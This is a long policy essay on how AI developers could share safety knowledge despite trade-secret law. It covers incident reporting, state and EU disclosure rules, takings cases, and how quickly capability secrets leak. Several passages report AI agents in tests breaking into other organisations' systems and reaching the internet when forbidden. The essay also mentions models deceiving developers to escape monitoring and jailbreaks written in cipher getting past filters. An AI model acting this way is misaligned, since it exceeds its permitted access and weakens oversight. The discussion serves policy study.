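The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents.

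The designers of a reporting system for AI failures would have to decide whether employees could report without their employer's approval. That option would have been valuable in late May, when one OpenAI team had noticed something that others had not understood. But an engineer who reported to an outside body today might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a proposed system that would at least let organisations report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The alliance would then analyse the reports and notify others. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, so the alliance would still need to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part.

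The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports. It warns that companies will share less if telling the Forum about a problem automatically means they must report it to a regulator. Its members have an interest in this view, but aviation supports part of it, since people report more freely to a body that can't punish them. However, airlines must also report serious events, so aviation doesn't support relying on voluntary channels alone.

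### What an incident report can safely include

An incident report may contain real commercial secrets, but much of what other developers need isn't among them:

| Part of the report | Commercial value to a competitor | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and when | Almost none | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |
| Who noticed, and how long it took | Almost none | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |
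| Which safeguards failed or were switched off | Low, unless it reveals how a filter works | Attackers could use it before the repair |
| The exact prompts or flaws involved | Moderate, as test data | Attackers could use them before the repair |
| Complete records of what the model did | Moderate or high, as training material and clues about an unreleased model | They may contain victims' data |
| The size, training and abilities of an unreleased model | High | Few, unless the abilities are dangerous |
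| How the developer repaired the problem | Low to high, depending on the method | Attackers could look for gaps in it |

After OpenAI's first announcement, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know. Many of their questions, including how long OpenAI took to detect the break-in, whether it had seen similar behaviour before and how the tested models' safeguards differed from those of public models, concerned the first three rows. OpenAI later answered many of these questions without revealing much about the model. It called the model "Internal Model 1" and described its size only by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

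The August report also contained findings that B could act on. OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the tests, and it estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Other developers don't need OpenAI's training methods to check whether they run similar tests without these protections.

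Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and promised to release one with light redactions. Protecting those organisations is a better reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, but it mainly justifies withholding the transcripts from the public. METR, which was discussing an independent review with Anthropic, could examine all the transcripts in confidence and report whether the published account was fair.

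### How to tell whether sharing works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because it can rise when developers become more honest or when their models fail more often. Counting repeated failures would be more informative. If one developer recognises a problem and another suffers from it a month later, the second developer either did not receive the warning or was not helped by it. Irregular's tests would be a good place to start, since investigators could establish when each company's incident occurred and who already knew about the problem.

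Developers could also record when they first had evidence of a failure, when they understood it, when they told others and when those others checked their own systems. OpenAI made its announcement about eight weeks after it first saw forbidden internet access, and Anthropic began its review two days later. In that case, recognizing the failure sooner inside OpenAI would have saved far more time than faster communication between the companies.

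The Forum's agreement would be easier to test. If a member shared a new jailbreak with the other members on 1 March, an auditor could try it on members' and non-members' models in February and again in April. Members may already have better safeguards, so the auditor would compare how much each group improved, and would also try similar jailbreaks that nobody had shared. If members improved more than non-members, but only on the shared jailbreak, the agreement was probably the cause. The auditor could publish the result without naming any company or revealing the jailbreaks.

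## When the law can make a developer reveal a secret

No industry body can force Developer A to share what it knows with Developer B, but a legislature can. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety work. But all four let developers keep trade secrets out of public disclosures, and most of what A could teach B about building its classifier is a trade secret.

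### What the four laws require

The three American laws share most of their wording. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the state rewrote it three months later to follow California's law closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer can hardly avoid these laws.

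The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever the developer's revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
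| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk tests | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries of the framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk, and a summary of the training data |
| What only officials get | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | The same | The same | Incident reports, a full report on each model, and more detail on request |
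| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the developer may remove | Whatever is "necessary" to protect trade secrets or security | The same | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Who can see what it removed | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |

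All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An American safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, which precautions it then takes and how it protects weights it has not released. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) call for it to describe "in detail" how it handles them, which may prove stricter.

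The EU's AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code explains how to comply with it. Developers who sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories must send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model's characteristics, risks and precautions before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). On request, they must also provide a detailed description of the model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards. No American state requires comparable disclosure.

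The incident reports differ just as much. The state laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer must eventually explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the failure and any safeguards that broke down. It must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

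Many failures never trigger these duties. In the three states, a "critical safety incident" mostly means that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophe has begun. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If A found that its classifier had missed requests in cipher for three weeks, it would not have to report this unless one of those requests had led to a disaster. The EU's code covers serious cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt, so it seems a better fit for incidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, but it also requires some serious harm before a report is due.

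### Whether competitors see any of it

B can read whatever A publishes, but a safety framework is little help in building a filter.

Developer B will not see developer A's incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from public-records laws. California's law lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets, but it does not list other developers. California must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Only a few companies are large enough to train these models, and few incidents will meet the definition, so officials may have to keep the yearly reports very vague to hide which company had an incident.

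New York gives its officials more discretion. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lets them include in their reports anything they consider relevant to frontier model safety, as long as it does not compromise trade secrets or security. They can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more, including information from after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

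Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets but does not stop them from issuing warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell every developer that a common type of filter misses requests written in cipher, without naming A or describing its classifier. Of the four laws, this one provides the clearest way for the information to get from A to B, but it does not require the office to issue such a warning.

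### Redactions that nobody has to check

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, argues that laws like these could fail because developers decide for themselves what to black out. Hattingh was writing about bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53.

The bills required developers to describe their testing procedures, which can be trade secrets. Suppose a developer invents a fast way to test for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy it after hearing only the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving the public unable to judge whether the test is any good. Developers may also redact more than the law allows, because a weak claim to secrecy works as well as a strong one until somebody challenges it.

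The final laws do little to resolve this. All three let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted text for five years. DLA Piper (2026) reads the Illinois law as leaving redactions to the developer's discretion.

The final laws give officials less access to unredacted documents than the bills did. Hattingh noted that every bill except California's let the state attorney general ask for the unredacted framework. The transparency section of New York's final law contains no such right. In Illinois, officials can ask for the auditor's report, but they receive it with the developer's redactions. Illinois lawmakers must have expected officials to obtain a full copy sometimes, because the law exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information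 requests.

The Illinois auditor gets to read everything. A can insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no notes away, but cannot make payment depend on the result. Since the audit covers compliance with the redaction rule, the auditor could report that A had redacted something that was not a trade secret. Hattingh doubted that auditors would have the interest or expertise to do this, since the developer chooses them and they have many other things to check. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out.

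Hattingh may underestimate what an attorney general could do in court. California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably isn't compliant. Once the state sued, it could demand the missing text as evidence. But it would first need a reason to be suspicious, and the developer's own description of the redaction may not provide one. A tip from an employee might, and SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from telling the attorney general about violations. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, so outside groups can't sue under them.

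The safety frameworks that developers have published suggest that the problem is vagueness rather than redaction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all issued frameworks in 2025 with no redactions, because the companies wrote them for the public. The Future of Life Institute complained that some more recent frameworks are vague. If a law only requires A to describe its approach, A can write that it uses automated filters and tests them regularly, and it then has no redactions to justify.

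Stricter rules on redaction would not fix this, and Hattingh accepts that developers would still have a lot of freedom over what to include. A law could instead specify the contents, for example by requiring A to publish the share of dangerous requests that got past its classifier in a named test. So far, Hattingh seems right about the gap in the law, but developers have had little need to use it.

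### When forced disclosure becomes a taking

Hattingh also worries that generous redaction rules could make stricter laws unconstitutional later. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret is worthless once everybody knows it, so a law that makes a company publish one may amount to taking property.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to publish much of the safety data and, in some cases, to use one company's data when considering a competitor's application. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets.

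The Supreme Court first held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep its data confidential. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

- After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and chose to submit them anyway in return for permission to sell. Using or publishing these data was not a taking.
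- From 1972 to 1978, the law had promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Breaking this promise could be a taking.
- Before 1972, the law had promised nothing. In an industry that the government had long regulated, Monsanto could not assume that the agency would stay silent forever, so this was not a taking either.

The Court lifted a lower court's order against the law because Monsanto could claim compensation for any data the government had taken. The government could therefore publish even the data from the middle period if it was willing to pay. This result was milder than the one Hattingh describes, in which the Court struck down part of the law.

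The Court explained in a footnote that if published data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company has lost money but not an advantage over competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret. By the same reasoning, A would have a weak claim if an incident-reporting law made it disclose that its classifier had failed and customers left. It would have a better claim if the law made it publish the attacks it had collected, because B could use those to improve its own filter.

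*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was less favourable to disclosure. A federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and let the state publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". Massachusetts had never promised to keep the ingredients secret. Hattingh explains that the court instead inferred a reasonable expectation of secrecy from a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

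The decision has limits as a precedent. The judges who ruled for the companies did not all give the same reasons, and another judge dissented. It also binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico. But its reasoning supports Hattingh's concern, since it means a company may acquire an expectation of secrecy just because governments have left it alone.

SB 53 expressly allows developers to redact trade secrets. If California later removed this permission, A could argue that it had invested in its classifier expecting the method to stay secret. California would reply that SB 53 only covers what A may remove from certain documents and does not address future laws. Anything A develops after a new law passes would be like Monsanto's data from after 1978, so the state's position seems stronger there.

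This helps AI regulators more than it helped the EPA. A pesticide study from 1975 could still be valuable ten years later. A will probably have replaced most of its classifier within two or three years, so a law that applied only to new methods would soon cover most of those in use.

A legislature could also offer something in return for the secret. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide, but Massachusetts gave the tobacco companies nothing new. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Illinois has a similar rule. A future law could make safety disclosures a condition of this filing, which would make the arrangement more like pesticide registration.

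Requiring disclosure in exchange for permission to sell a model might not hold up in court. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products and information on their hazards. Much would therefore depend on whether judges saw a frontier model as a dangerous product, like the pesticides in *Monsanto*, or an ordinary one. There is a good argument that a model that could help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous, but most of A's customers use its model for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

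### xAI's challenge to California

A lawsuit by xAI over another California law, AB 2013, is testing some of these questions. The law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether any of it was under copyright. It covers systems released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets, which makes it a more direct test than SB 53.

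xAI sued in December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company had explained in general terms why datasets are valuable, but had not identified a particular secret that the required summary would expose.

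That decision left the law in force but did not settle whether it is constitutional. A company with stronger evidence might do better, though it would have to show the court in confidence what the secret was and how even a short summary would reveal it. xAI also collected some of its data before the law existed. That may not help its case much under *Monsanto* if nobody had promised confidentiality, but under the reasoning of *Philip Morris*, decades of letting software companies keep their data private might be enough without such a promise.

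Hattingh expects the First Amendment to be less of an obstacle if a law requires only factual statements reasonably related to safety. This seems right for test results and dates. It is less certain for a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is, because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies explain their views on hate speech and misinformation.

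### A public-interest exception or better supervision

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a clause forbidding developers to redact a trade secret that the public needs in order to be "reasonably" informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still withhold it for another reason, such as public safety. The second is a procedure for checking redactions. A developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend them or suggest another way to inform the public, and would publish the corrected version.

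In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) oppose broad exceptions of the first kind. They also want the public to know more about AI, but expect such exceptions to create uncertainty, cover too much and achieve little. They would rather give third parties a role in transparency and appoint stewards to act in the public interest.

Hattingh's clause does have the first of these problems, because A and the attorney general could easily disagree about what the public needs, and only a court ruling would settle it. The clause might also reveal too much to competitors. If the public can't judge A's classifier without knowing how A trained it, A would have to publish the training method, and B could copy it. Supporters of publication would welcome this for a technique that only improved safety, but the clause could also force A to publish a method that made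 models more capable.

Supervision avoids this because an expert can examine the method without publishing it. But B then learns nothing unless the expert can pass on a lesson. In Illinois, an auditor who saw A's cipher problem could mention it in the audit report, but A could redact it as a trade secret or a security risk. To spread safety knowledge, the expert would need permission to warn other developers.

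The two proposals can be combined. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can differ by audience and happen in stages. They suggest starting with a system's error rates, which reveal little to competitors, and requiring more if these look suspicious. They are mainly concerned with systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, but the idea also suits A's classifier. A could publish how often the classifier misses dangerous requests, and a regulator could demand the details if the figure was unusually high.

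European courts already have some practice at weighing secrets against other interests. In a 2024 ruling on competition investigations, Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing a trade secret was suitable, necessary and appropriate (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A test like this is also uncertain, but it lets a court order the release of part of a document.

### How pesticide and chemical law divides the secret

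Since the 1978 change that Monsanto challenged, pesticide law has let the public obtain the methods and results of safety tests on registered pesticides, even if the company considers them trade secrets. The company can normally keep secret its manufacturing process and the identity of ingredients that don't kill pests. The agency can release this information too if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, but it must give the company notice and time to go to court.

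Congress also tried to stop competitors from taking advantage of a company's test data. The agency may not knowingly give the data to anyone working for a business that sells pesticides abroad, which rules out most of the large manufacturers. For a new active ingredient, competitors can't rely on the original company's data in their own applications for ten years without its permission. After that, they can rely on the data if they offer to pay, a requirement that ends 15 years after the company submitted the data. If the two sides can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it.

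A similar law for A's classifier would make the test results public but leave the training examples, thresholds and code secret. It would need another exception for working attacks, which are more dangerous to publish than most pesticide studies. B would learn that filters of this type miss requests in cipher, but not how to build A's filter, so the pesticide model is better at spreading knowledge of failures than at spreading safety techniques. The payment rule might help with expensive tests, since B could check its own model with A's collection of dangerous requests and pay A a share of what the collection cost.

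Companies can come to claim secrecy routinely when officials may check their claims but rarely do, as happened under the law on industrial chemicals. In 2005, Congress's auditor reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged the claims in around 14 such filings a year. SB 53 has a similar arrangement, but officials do not receive the secret text.

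Congress tightened the chemical rules in 2016. Companies must now justify most secrecy claims when they make them. The agency has 90 days to review all claims that hide the identity of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. Protection generally ends after ten years unless the company justifies it again. Another federal law, on hazardous chemicals stored in communities, lets members of the public petition the agency to review a secrecy claim and penalises frivolous claims. Both laws would be practical models for AI. Frontier developers together publish a few dozen documents a year, so a small office could read every redaction. Protection for two years would suit the field better than ten.

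### Rulings and records that would settle how far the duties go

A final judgment on xAI's takings claim would be the most useful ruling, especially if an appeals court explained whether a developer can expect secrecy that nobody has promised. It would also help if California's attorney general challenged even one unnecessary redaction and won. Developers everywhere would then learn what counts as a "necessary" redaction, and they might redact less without any change to the law.

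The developers' documents could show sooner whether redaction is a serious problem. Each published redaction should come with a description and a reason, so researchers could count how many rely on trade secrets and how many on security. They should also record which of the ten required subjects a framework covers only in general terms, because a count of redactions would miss what the developer never wrote down. An official with access to the full text could check a random sample. The first documents under SB 53 date from early 2026, and developers may discard the unredacted versions after five years, so the official would have to do this by about the end of 2030.

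California's first yearly incident report will show how much officials think they can reveal. A simple test of its usefulness would be to give it to the safety teams at several developers and ask whether it led them to check anything new. The EU's AI Office could run the same test with a warning under Article 78. If A's report of a failure led to a warning in March and B found the same weakness in its own filter in April, the law would have spread safety knowledge between competitors without revealing A's method.

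## How capability secrets spread, and what safety research reveals of them

The disclosure laws let Developer A keep its capability insights secret, as supporters of secrecy think it should. But secrecy gives A time for safety work only if competitors don't soon learn those insights, and A can share its safety techniques only if they don't reveal them. AI developers usually seem to catch up with one another within months. Most safety research reveals little about how to build a stronger model, but some reveals more, including research on the most widely used safety technique.

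### How long secrets last in other industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how soon rivals learned about new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Processes took somewhat longer to leak than products, probably because a company can use a process inside its own factory. A company that hosts an AI model can likewise keep its training process in-house.

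A company can keep its lead well after its secret gets out, because rivals who know how something works may still need a long time to copy it. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators took about 70% as long as the original inventor.

Publishing seems to help ideas spread faster. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to move between firms. The most common delay averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These delays are much longer than those Mansfield found, partly because they include the time the second firm took to finish and publish work of its own.

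### From o1 to R1

The best-documented AI case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI revealed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It published graphs showing that o1 got better at mathematics with more training and more time to think.

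OpenAI did not reveal the training algorithm, the data or how it calculated the rewards. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one reason for this.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, it released R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2%. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

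The central part of DeepSeek's method is fairly simple:

1. Start with an ordinary language model and give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Have the model write several answers to each problem.
3. Reward each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation.
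5. Adjust the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Repeating this many times raised the model's result in the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added further stages to make the reasoning more readable and the model more useful for other tasks.

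DeepSeek also described two approaches that it could not get to work. One scored each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through possible next steps as a chess program does. The drafters of the Uniform Act thought that this kind of knowledge of failed research could be very valuable to a competitor.

OpenAI's secrecy doesn't seem to have delayed DeepSeek for long, partly because DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. It had published its method of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar approach to reasoning the same week DeepSeek released R1. One company's secrecy can't do much to stop others that are close to the same discovery.

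R1 may also have learned something from OpenAI's models. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained some. Either way, OpenAI lost much of its lead without publishing its method. Within days of the paper's first release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a small scale for less than $30 of computing.

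### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted models by an average of four months since the start of the year. Its most recent estimate, from October 2026, covers only the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The best open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the leading hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

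The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in cyber capabilities, because this lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI found that the lag had shrunk to between four and seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares the results of 17 tests and finds a longer lag on tests with private questions.

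| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's 2026 analysis | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
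| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the public tests. Estimates based on public tests may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are.

These estimates also measure how long ago the leaders reached a competitor's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this differs from how long the competitor will take to reach the leaders' present level. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and the best hosted models had since reached about 158. Moonshot's lag by this measure was about five months, but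 nobody could know in April how long it would need to gain the roughly six points that separated it from the best models.

Single results can also be misleading. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on important tests (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). But Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities is still barely within Amodei's range.

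In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against abandoning safety rules to win a race with China, because a lead that disappears in months isn't worth a permanent loss of safety. The article cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The same evidence is a problem for supporters of secrecy, because the leader in Bostrom's example needs six months to make its system safe, which is about as long as the whole lag in cyber capabilities.

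The leader may have much less time than that, because its closest competitors are other frontier developers. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released models that scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index, and their margins of error overlapped. If the leader paused for six months, another frontier developer could overtake it even if no open-weight developer did.

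However, the lag doesn't measure how long secrets last, because some of it comes from differences in computing power and some catching up would happen even without leaks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more companies can afford it. They also let the biggest spenders reach higher levels with the same money, so those companies can stay ahead.

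The cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues expect secret algorithms to widen the leaders' advantage, since competitors would benefit only from improvements that become public. So secrecy may have lengthened the time competitors take to catch up.

### Staff who change employers

California, where many frontier developers are based, has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century. An engineer can leave one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday. Some other American states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California's courts reject this argument, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete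 agreement.

An engineer who moves from company A to company B is not allowed to take A's documents or use its secrets, but even a hint about which kinds of research are promising can be valuable. An engineer who knows that A spent a year on an approach and gave up may discourage B from trying it without describing A's experiments.

Britain lets employers enforce reasonable non-compete agreements. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in London from joining competitors for up to a year. A year is long compared with the lags in the table, so these agreements could protect capability insights better than a lawsuit.

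Noncompete agreements would also slow the spread of safety techniques, because safety researchers change employers too. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback. In May 2024, he left OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on the control of very capable AI, and joined Anthropic to continue similar work. California's law made this move easy. A one-year noncompete would have kept his experience out of both companies during that year.

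### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a competitor's model without hiring anyone. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the new model can learn from examples of good answers.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek measured the advantage of training on another model's reasoning. A smaller model solved 47.0% of the competition problems when trained directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead on R1's answers, which included its reasoning. OpenAI probably hid o1's reasoning to prevent this sort of copying, since a student model learns much less from final answers alone.

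Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its claim about MiniMax is accurate, some of a model's abilities can start to leak within a day of its release.

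It is harder to say how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. They have a strong reason to use it because they have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. But DeepSeek developed its group-comparison method itself. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and describes distillation mainly as a cheap way to close the last part of the gap.

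Distillation spreads capability much better than it spreads safety. If company B trains its model on answers from company A's model, B's model gains some of the original's skill at mathematics, but B doesn't get the safety classifier that A runs alongside its model. B could also train its model to imitate A's refusals, but has little commercial reason to collect them. Open-weight models seem to fit this pattern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* concludes that their safety has not kept up with their capability.

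Keeping everything secret therefore has a perverse result, because A's competitors can still learn much of what makes its model capable by questioning the model, but they learn little about A's safety techniques unless A explains them.

### Theft, and learning that something is possible

Thieves can take information that people can't get by querying a model. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In early 2023, a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, and *The New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later.

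A thief who took an AI lab's model weights could run the model immediately but would not necessarily know how to train the next one. A training insight may be more valuable in the long run and much easier to take. An insight such as "reward only the final answer" can be sent in a text message, whereas the weights of a large model can fill several hard drives.

Competitors can also benefit from learning only that something works. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed every other developer that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked and was worth spending heavily on. Reuters had given an earlier hint in November 2023, when it reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about an internal project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems.

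No legal protection can stop this. A has to show customers what its model can do to sell it, and competitors will see that too, so A could delay them only by delaying the product.

### What trade secret lawsuits have achieved

Lawsuits over AI trade secrets have stopped some people from using copied files, but they have done little so far to stop competitors from learning about training methods. The clearest test was xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which xAI alleged that eight of its employees left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and that two of them took source code or other confidential material.

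One of the two, Xuechen Li, had worked on reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 model. While applying for a job at OpenAI, Li gave a presentation on past work. According to xAI, the slides described its training recipes, which worked best and what had gone wrong. The first slide had the words "confidential material" on it.

In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives several reasons:

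- Employers routinely ask applicants about their previous work, so OpenAI's request for a presentation did not amount to encouraging Li to reveal secrets.
- xAI had not shown how much detail Li gave, or that OpenAI's engineers should have recognised any of it as a trade secret.
- The word "confidential" might have referred to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private.
- Even if Li did reveal secrets, a company that passively receives a secret has not "acquired" it under the federal statute.

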